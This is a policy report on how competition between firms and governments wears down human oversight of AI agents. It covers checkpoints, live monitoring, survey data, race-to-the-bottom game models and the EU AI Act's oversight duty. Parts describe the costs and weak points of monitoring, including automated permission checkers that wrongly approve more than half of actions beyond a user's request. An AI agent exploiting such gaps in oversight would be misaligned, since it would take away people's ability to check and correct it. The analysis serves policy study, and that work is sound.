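# Policies to keep competition from eroding human oversight of AI agents

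## What oversight of AI agents is and why competition wears it down

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. An agent with access to an email account can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot can only draft one for a person to send. Agents get that access through tools, small programs that connect a language model to a database, a payment service or a web browser. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add that such systems pursue complex goals "with only limited human oversight".

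Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people understand, check, stop or correct what an AI system does. It takes time and money, and unless somebody else requires a minimum, the firm that runs the agent decides how much to provide. A firm can then undercut competitors that supervise their agents more.

### Three forms of oversight

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy, and either refunds the customer or sends a refusal.

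The shop can put a checkpoint before that last step, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's decision before it acts. The agent prepares the refund, but the payment goes out only after an employee approves it, so the employee can catch mistakes before they reach the customer. The shop might do this for every refund or only for those above $200.

Under live monitoring, a person watches the running system and can step in, but does not approve each action. The employee sees refunds as the agent makes them, perhaps with a program that flags odd ones, and can halt the agent. If the agent starts paying claims twice, the first few duplicate payments will go out before the employee reacts and stops the rest.

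After-the-fact review means people check all or a sample of an agent's actions afterward. On Friday the employee reads fifty of the week's decisions. The shop can still write to a customer whom the agent wrongly refused, but it will probably not recover money from a fraudster.

### What a checkpoint costs

Suppose the shop receives 960 requests in an eight-hour day. One copy of the agent handles each request in 30 seconds. An employee who costs the shop $30 an hour needs three minutes to check a decision properly, so a checkpoint on every request costs $1.50 per request, or $1,440 a day. Checking only the riskiest 5% costs $72 a day, as does reviewing a sample of the same size afterwards. Having one person watch the screen all day costs $240.

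Besides adding wages, human review limits the shop's output. One copy of the agent handles 120 requests an hour and one reviewer handles 20, so with a checkpoint on every request, it takes six reviewers to keep up with one copy. A second copy is cheap to start, but it adds no output until the shop hires more reviewers. Requests that arrive at night wait until reviewers return in the morning.

These numbers are invented, but research on working agents suggests which burdens of oversight matter most. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. Among the builders, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason for using agents and 72% gave fewer hours of human work, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk. Having a person check every action uses up some of the hours that the agent was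 meant to save. The interviewed teams also described the cost of running the model as negligible compared with the cost of expert labor, which would make the reviewer the largest remaining expense. Delay seems to matter less, since 66% of the builders could accept response times of minutes or longer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure for the whole burden, based on the company's coding agent. Among business customers that had adopted it, people who let an automated check replace their own approvals submitted about 25% more packages of finished code. The comparison was not an experiment, and the keenest programmers may have been the first to switch.

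Live monitoring is cheaper per action but still has substantial costs. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) list those costs for a bank: storing a record of every step, running further AI models to flag trouble, and paying people with enough expertise to judge the flagged cases. The cost of running the models can fall quickly, but there is no comparable shortcut for human judgment. Anthropic cut the extra computing for one such filter from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what looked risky. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that engineering budgets, more than risk, now determine what firms monitor.

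### Who bears the harm

Some of an agent's mistakes harm its owner, who then has good reason to add a checkpoint. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

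A wrong refusal, by contrast, saves the shop the price of a kettle at the customer's expense, and many customers will not bother to complain. If the agent leaks card details, the cardholders and their banks bear much of the loss. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The users had no say in how closely Meta watched that agent. Lawsuits, fines and lost reputation make the firm bear part of such harm, but only when somebody notices it and traces it to the agent. A firm that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on oversight than it would if it bore all the losses.

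Competition makes the gap wider. Shoppers compare prices and delivery times, but they cannot see whether a person looked at anyone's refund. A shop that spends $1.50 on checking each request must recover that money, while a rival that checks one in twenty spends less than eight cents per request on average. This can start a race to the bottom, in which competitors, or the governments that regulate them, lower safeguards in turn because each fears losing business to the others.

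### How far oversight has shrunk

Agents now do more that might need checking. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein separated tools that read or analyze data from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. They make up 36% of the tools published. Stein could match downloads to only about a fifth of the tool packages, and downloads may reflect what developers try out more than what businesses run every day. About 90% of the downloads are for software work. The data don't show whether a person approved the actions.

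The most striking figures on approval come from JumpCloud, which sells software for controlling what employees and AI agents can access, and so gains when customers worry about unsupervised agents. For *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who’s Governing Them?*, JumpCloud surveyed 800 IT leaders at British and American organizations with 200 to 2,500 employees. In mid-2026, 25% required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. The share allowing full autonomy without human review rose from 11% to 26%, and 44% relied on automated review afterwards. JumpCloud calls these trends "directional" because the wording of the questions, the answer options and the mix of respondents all changed between the two surveys. Those changes could explain much of the fifteen-point fall. A comparison within the later survey avoids this problem. It found that 35% of the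 organizations furthest along with AI let high-risk actions go ahead unreviewed, compared with 21% of the least advanced.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, has less commercial interest in the results, though it does offer courses in AI auditing. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people in those professions, and 36% said that people at their organization approve most AI actions beforehand. Another 26% said that people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said that people step in only when they receive an alert, and 20% did not know how their organization oversees AI decisions. The poll covers AI actions of every kind, risky or not. It also measures oversight at only one point in time, so it supports JumpCloud's account of the current level of oversight better than its account of the decline.

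Surveys of large companies suggest the opposite. The consulting firm KPMG polls leaders of American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. According to KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026), 63% of these companies require human validation of agents' outputs, up from 22% a year before. KPMG's slides for the same quarter, *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), give the figure as 57% and specify that a person validates outputs but does not oversee each action or decision. The figure was 52% in *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), though with 204 respondents the five-point drop may be chance. KPMG reported that by the third quarter, 49% of companies had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide alone.

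Both sets of surveys can be right. If a shop's AI agent issues refunds all day without approval and a manager signs off on the totals in the evening, KPMG would count the shop as having human validation, while JumpCloud would count it as having no prior review. The results may also differ because large companies are more careful than mid-sized ones.

In 2025, most firms gave agents little autonomy. A survey that Pan and colleagues ran from July to October of that year found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Respondents came largely through professional networks and events, so the percentage is a rough guide. In a vendor-sponsored survey of 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), 39% restricted agents to supervised uses or to processes outside the core of the business.

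Developers' usage records show what people do, not just what managers report in surveys. Anthropic has published the most. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each action. In the February 2026 study, new users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed, or in this report's terms, from checkpoints to live monitoring. Across the wider range of agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made those classifications, often without access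 to the customer's full system.

Human checks on agents had weakened further by the summer. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing approvals for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but a 97% approval rate is also consistent with nominal oversight, which is review that formally takes place but is unlikely to change the outcome.

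Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans from August 14. In this mode a program, instead of a person, makes the routine decision about whether each action may proceed. It brings the user back in if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In Anthropic's tests the program stopped more dangerous commands than people did. But *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the automated checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved more than half of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

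The evidence that oversight is declining is good for coding agents, where a leading developer has logged the decline and then built reduced oversight into its product, but weak for firms in general. The evidence that competition is the cause is weaker still. People also drop checkpoints because they trust a tool or find the prompts irritating. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were moving towards switching off the checks entirely. Competition between firms may drive the demand for speed, but the usage records cannot show whether it does.

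### A promise that gave way

The effect of competition is clearer in a different kind of safeguard, a developer's promise about its own conduct. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. On February 24, 2026 it replaced that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of its goals are nonbinding public targets. Anthropic's commitment to delay now depends on its position relative to competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the revised condition, under which the company will delay as needed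 "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons for the company's decision: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy also added regular published risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Rivalry was therefore one of several causes the company named. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

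Law is one way to hold the competitors it covers to a minimum level of supervision. Legislators can impose a general duty of human oversight, as in the EU AI Act, or require a minimum number of workers, as in crew rules for trains and aircraft. They can also reserve the final decision for a licensed professional, as with clinician review of medical AI, or require more human checks on actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. Industry bodies can set technical standards for their members, and buyers and insurers can make supervision a condition of a contract or an insurance policy. Where competitors answer to different governments, the minimum may have to come from uniform national rules or from agreements between states.

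## How a minimum standard changes what rivals do

A minimum standard is a level of supervision that every firm under the rule must meet. It makes supervision the more profitable choice for a firm that would otherwise lose business by paying for it. Researchers have mostly studied this effect with games, which are small mathematical models where each player's earnings depend on what the others do.

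### Two shops and a fine

Suppose two online shops use AI agents to handle refunds, and each must decide whether to pay employees to supervise its agent. If both supervise, each earns $10,000 a month. If only one supervises, it earns $5,000, while the other cuts its prices, draws customers away and earns $14,000. If neither supervises, both cut prices and their agents' mistakes go unchecked, so each earns $7,000.

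| Monthly profit, in thousands of dollars | Shop B supervises | Shop B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A supervises | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 14 |
| Shop A does not | A 14, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

Shop A earns more without supervision whatever Shop B does: $14,000 instead of $10,000 if B supervises, and $7,000 instead of $5,000 if B does not. B faces the same choice. Both therefore stop supervising and earn $7,000 each, although each would earn $10,000 if both supervised. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

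Suppose the law requires supervision. Each month, inspectors have a probability q of catching a shop that breaks the rule and fining it F, so breaking the rule costs qF on average. If its rival supervises, a shop expects 14 − qF from breaking the rule and 10 from supervising, so supervising pays better when qF exceeds 4. If its rival does not supervise, the shop expects 7 − qF from breaking the rule and 5 from supervising, so supervising pays better when qF exceeds 2. Supervising is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does if qF exceeds 4. If inspectors catch one violation in five (q = 0.2), the fine must exceed $20,000.

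A fine that is somewhat too small can be worse for honest firms than no fine. A $15,000 fine has an expected cost of $3,000. A shop that drops supervision while its rival keeps it still comes out ahead, with $11,000, and treats the fine as a business expense. The rival will keep supervising, because it expects to earn $5,000 that way and only $4,000 if it also drops supervision. The law-abiding shop therefore earns less than the $7,000 it would have made with no rule.

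The calculation assumes that inspectors can observe supervision. From a log of approvals, they can tell that an employee clicked a button, but not whether the employee read anything. If nominal oversight satisfies the inspectors, their chance of catching the real violation is close to zero, and no realistic fine is large enough to deter it.

The rule must also apply to every rival. If it applies only to Shop A, A supervises and earns $5,000 while B earns $14,000, so A has a strong reason to move its business outside the rule's scope.

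Finally, a fine deters violations only if violators actually pay it. A fine above $20,000 is more than the $14,000 that a violator earns in a month. If a regulator can collect only $14,000, inspectors must catch more than 29% of violations, even if the official fine is higher.

Because the shops compete month after month, they have some reason to supervise their agents even without a rule. If A stops and B responds by stopping too, A gains $4,000 once and then loses $3,000 in every later month. This deters A only if B notices that A has stopped. B can see A's prices but not its refund desk, so A could keep its advantage for a long time.

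### Races to be first

AI developers may compete for something that only one can win, such as a lasting lead, and most formal work on competition and AI safety concerns this kind of race. Like the shops, developers in these models gain by taking less care, although they choose how carefully to build AI rather than how closely to supervise it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not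 mind who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With enmity e, winning rather than losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ is at least en. Below full safety, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity.

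Information makes matters worse. If each team knows its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a close race is a dangerous one. (Both formulas stop at full safety, s = 1.) With μ = 2 and e = 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
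|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding a minimum standard to this model shows why competitors might welcome one. Five teams that know nothing about capabilities each choose s = 0.4. A rule that held all five at 0.8 would cut the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%. Each team would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected payoff would double.

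### When regulating a race does harm

A minimum standard is less clearly useful in the models of The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and their co-authors, because taking risks sometimes benefits the whole group. The models use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever earns more. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race in which developers need W rounds of work to reach a large prize B and share a smaller benefit in each round. A safe developer pays a cost every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything. Inspectors may also catch it in any round, in which case it loses that round's benefit.

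When the prize is large and near, the smaller benefits hardly matter. Two safe developers share the prize, so each gets B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers reach it v times faster but lose it with probability p, so each expects (1 − p)vB/(2W) per round. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

Safety spreads by imitation only if the risk, p, is higher than that, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it competes with a safe one. Summed over both kinds of opponent, safety earns B/2W and risk-taking earns (1 − p)3vB/2W, so safety earns more only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v).

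If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the chance of a setback are 33% and 78%. Between them, regulation helps because developers tend to choose unsafe work, even though all would earn more if everyone worked safely. Above 78%, they choose safety without a rule. Below 33%, a safety rule lowers average earnings because the extra speed is worth the risk. With more than two developers, regulation helps over a wider range. In a long race, the per-round benefits matter more than the prize, and behavior depends largely on the chance that unsafe work is detected. If setbacks are also unlikely, strict monitoring can discourage risks worth taking.

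These warnings about overregulation depend on how the model measures welfare. Han and colleagues average the developers' earnings, which leaves out harm to anyone else, such as when an agent wrongly denies a customer a refund. Where an agent's mistakes mostly hurt outsiders, a rule can be worth having even if it leaves the developers poorer.

A regulator would also need to know p and v, which are hard to estimate for a new technology. Two later papers examine ways around this problem. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that rewarding safe developers can, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping it safe, whereas punishing unsafe ones can stifle innovation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021)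 models a system in which developers choose whether to pledge safety, and only those who break their pledge are punished. In the middle range, such pledges improved safety more than punishment alone did, and they left low-risk races largely unrestricted. That result depends on the penalty for breaking a pledge, but Anthropic could rewrite its 2023 promise to pause on its own.

People who play such a race do not respond to risk quite as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose between safe moves of one step and unsafe moves of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves raised a player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference.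 In later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the strongest predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this effect was weaker. If firms react in the same way, one visible violation could spread, and catching violators quickly might matter more than raising the fine.

### What the newest race models add

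*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear of a catastrophe would restrain competitors without a rule. If a catastrophe would hurt every developer equally no matter who caused it, a developer would suffer the same harm whether it moved first or let a rival do so. That harm therefore gives it no reason to hold back. A fine does, because only the violator pays it.

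Restraint is possible when competitors can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. When this danger is low, both firms race. When it is medium, either racing or restraint can last. When it is high, firms that maximize profit will not keep racing. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

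This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowledge of rivals raises the danger. But their teams choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also punish a rival by speeding up. Supervising refunds is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, because shops can change their policy every month. But a wrongly refused refund does not put either shop out of business, so the danger is too low for restraint to hold on its own.

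A rule that binds every lab can still fail if it covers the wrong activity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. In its illustrative starting scenario, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers this only to 53.6%, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. If just one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears.

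The reasoning does not depend on the percentages, which follow from the scenario and are weak evidence about real risk. Labs that must spend more on safety still gain as much as before from being faster. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. A law on AI agents could have the same gap if it required shops to employ reviewers but did not limit how many decisions each one handled. Shops could then keep competing by rushing their reviewers.

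### When supervision pays without a rule

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that regulation, liability and customers already make established industries pay for much of the harm they cause. In the game of the two shops, lawsuits and lost sales that cost a careless shop more than $4,000 a month would have the same effect as the fine.

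Weaker incentives can help if the shops trust each other. Suppose customers punish a shop for being careless when its rival is not, cutting its earnings from $14,000 to $9,000, and the other payoffs stay the same. Supervision now pays better if the rival supervises ($10,000 against $9,000) but worse if the rival does not ($5,000 against $7,000). Each shop will supervise only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. This trust is the first of five conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues list. The other four concern the payoffs, such as how much a firm loses when it cooperates and its rival does not. A rule can make up for missing trust here with an expected fine just above $2,000, half of what the original game required.

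Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted that existing incentives would be strong enough for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex system is, and its developer may not be able to measure that either. They also noted that the problem shrinks if being first brings little advantage.

Competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Each business bears the cost of its own accidents, so a safer system lowers its costs and helps it take sales from rivals. The businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little because it bargains over its fees and captures only part of the benefit. In this model, a minimum standard for the businesses has an effect only if it is stricter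 than what they would have chosen anyway.

The result assumes that businesses bear the losses from their accidents. Tsoy's reasoning applies fairly well to a shop whose agent leaks card details, because the shop may lose customers. It does not apply when the agent wrongly refuses a customer's request, because the refusal saves the shop money.

When a minimum binds, its effect depends on which company in the supply chain must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak minimum for the business that deploys an AI system can make the system less safe. Suppose a developer and a deployer split revenue evenly, each unit of safety brings in 4 in revenue, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit and earns 3, and the product's safety is 2. If the law requires the deployer to bring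 the product's safety to at least 1.6, the developer can add nothing, because the deployer must then supply the whole amount. The developer earns 3.2, the deployer earns 0.64, which is still better than quitting, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

A minimum for both companies avoids this. If the developer must add at least 1.1 and the finished product must reach 2.2, each company adds 1.1 and earns 3.19. Both are better off than without a rule, and the product is safer. The backfiring does not occur in Tsoy's model, and Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and competition. Neither model has been compared with data from real companies, so the backfiring is a risk to check for, not a reason to expect every weak rule to fail.

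### Whether governments race to the bottom

Governments can also race to the bottom. The fear that states will do so is a standard argument for national minimum standards in environmental law, according to Peter Swire, an American legal scholar.

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, attacked this argument in 1992. A state that attracts a factory by relaxing its rules gains jobs and tax revenue, but its residents breathe the dirtier air. If the state weighs both, it will relax its rules only as far as its residents benefit. Competition between states then resembles competition between sellers, which most economists welcome. In *Federalism and Interstate Externalities*, Revesz adds that even if there were a harmful race, a national environmental minimum would only shift it elsewhere, because states could compete by cutting taxes or weakening other rules.

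Revesz accepts a different argument for national rules, based on harm that crosses borders. Suppose a state would gain 4 by relaxing its oversight rules to attract a company whose AI agents would do 6 of harm. If all the harm would fall on the state's own residents, the state keeps its rules. If 5 of the 6 would fall on people elsewhere, the state would lose only 1, so it relaxes them. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* calls this argument "analytically unimpeachable" where states cannot bargain with each other, but calls the race-to-the-bottom argument "analytically flawed" as a general case for national minimums. An agent that runs in one state can serve customers in all fifty, so the argument Revesz accepts is probably the stronger one for AI agents.

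Revesz has answered several critics, including Swire, but the historical record does not settle the dispute. According to Swire, many people around 1970 thought the states had failed badly on the environment, yet many states later built large and sophisticated environmental agencies. That is hard to reconcile with a steady race to the bottom. But national minimums were in force for much of that time, so the record cannot show what the states would have done without them.

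One government's strict standard can also lead others to tighten theirs. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers built cars that met the limits to keep selling in such a large market, and other states later adopted the same limits. Companies that already meet a strict standard have a reason to support it elsewhere, since it raises costs for rivals that do not.

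Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described a similar "Brussels effect" for the European Union and has documented it in areas such as data protection, competition policy and environmental standards. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* attributes the effect to the size of the EU's consumer market and the EU's reputation as a regulator. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguish a "de facto" form, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a "de jure" form, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

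The evidence that the EU AI Act has had a de facto effect is weak. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those that mention the Act in their published governance information, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. But a company can mention the Act without changing its products, and a foreign company that sells in the EU has to follow EU law there in any case. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* makes the same distinction and says that a true Brussels effect requires EU rules to become worldwide standards through the pull of the EU market. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to earlier digital laws by changing only their European services or making separate versions for Europe.

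Human oversight is especially easy to limit to one region. A carmaker saves money by building one engine for every market, and an AI developer may save money by training one model. But a shop that hires people to review its European refunds saves nothing by reviewing American ones too, because each review takes another three minutes of an employee's time. Companies may use the checkpoint software outside Europe, but they probably will not hire people to staff it there.

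Few governments have copied the EU AI Act. Canada and Brazil had moved closest to the EU's approach when the Washington think tank CEPA reviewed the field in *Burying the Brussels Effect*. South Korea's AI law and Japan's AI bill avoided the stricter requirements, according to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, although some observers describe both as influenced by the EU.

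## The human-oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates a general duty of human oversight for certain AI systems, whichever company sells or uses them in the EU. The duty is in principle a minimum standard, but it leaves out many agents. It also focuses more on whether people can oversee a system than on how closely they do. Its main provisions do not apply until December 2027, so it has no track record yet.

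The Act entered into force in August 2024 and treats AI much like other products whose safety the EU regulates. It divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. Three articles define the oversight duty. *Article 6* determines which systems are high-risk and so fall under the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. *Article 14* sets out what the provider must build into those systems, and *Article 26* sets out what the deployer must do.

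### Which systems are high-risk

The Act does not define AI agents, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. It treats an agent like any other AI system and classifies it by where people use it, not how it works.

Some systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 to amend the Act, narrowed this category. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

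Other systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(3) exempts a system in these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
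- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares material for an assessment.

Software that only sorts job applications into folders by job title might qualify for the exemption. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database.

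Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends heavily on its "intended purpose", which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider could therefore try to escape the duty by relabeling its product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that harder. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

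Having a person make the final decision does not take a system out of the high-risk category either. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems. A hiring tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, as Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. If human approval were enough to change the classification, a company could avoid the oversight duty by having an employee click "approve".

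### What providers build and deployers do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to adopt, or do both. The design must enable the people in charge, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

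- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

*Recital 73*, an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that some systems should have built-in limits they cannot override. For an agent that makes payments, this could mean a spending cap that the bank enforces.

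The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. It must also assign oversight to competent people and support them, as the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), explains. If a risk appears, the deployer must suspend the system and inform those concerned. Under Article 26, an employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

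Neither article sets a number of reviewers or a minimum time for each decision, so companies can still compete by rushing their reviewers, at least until a regulator or court finds the oversight is no longer effective. The reviewers may then take the blame for whatever they miss. In a legal study cited by Nannini and colleagues, Fink warns that an overseer could become a "liability sponge" for failures that no overseer could realistically prevent.

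The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception could remove the check from some of the technology's most important uses.

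### Being able to intervene and having to approve

The two-person check requires human approval before action is taken. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires only that people be able to step in, so an agent can act without prior approval and still comply.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that the necessary form of oversight depends on the provider's risk assessment. Live monitoring or after-the-fact review can be enough if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is acceptable without prior approval. Some actions are hard to undo, such as emailing an outsider, making a payment or changing a live database. If a mistake in such an action would create an unacceptable risk, a person must be able to intervene before the action takes effect.

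The provider assesses its own compliance, even though its product can be more attractive to customers if it needs fewer human reviewers. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Parliament and Council. The maker of a hiring agent therefore does not need an outside assessor, although the authorities can check its assessment later.

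Better software could reduce the delays that checkpoints cause. Nannini and colleagues propose that when one action is waiting for approval, an agent should pause only the steps that depend on it. While a recruiter considers whether to reject one applicant, for instance, the agent could keep scheduling interviews with others. Without such a design, they warn, delays would give organizations a reason to cut back on oversight.

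### A hiring agent and a travel agent

Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to read CVs, rank applicants, schedule interviews and email rejections. Annex III lists recruitment among its uses. Ranking applicants means evaluating people from their personal data, so it very likely counts as profiling, which would rule out the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. A separate tool that only finds free times in the interviewers' calendars might qualify for the exemption, but Nannini and colleagues say the employment category covers scheduling that depends on applicants' attributes.

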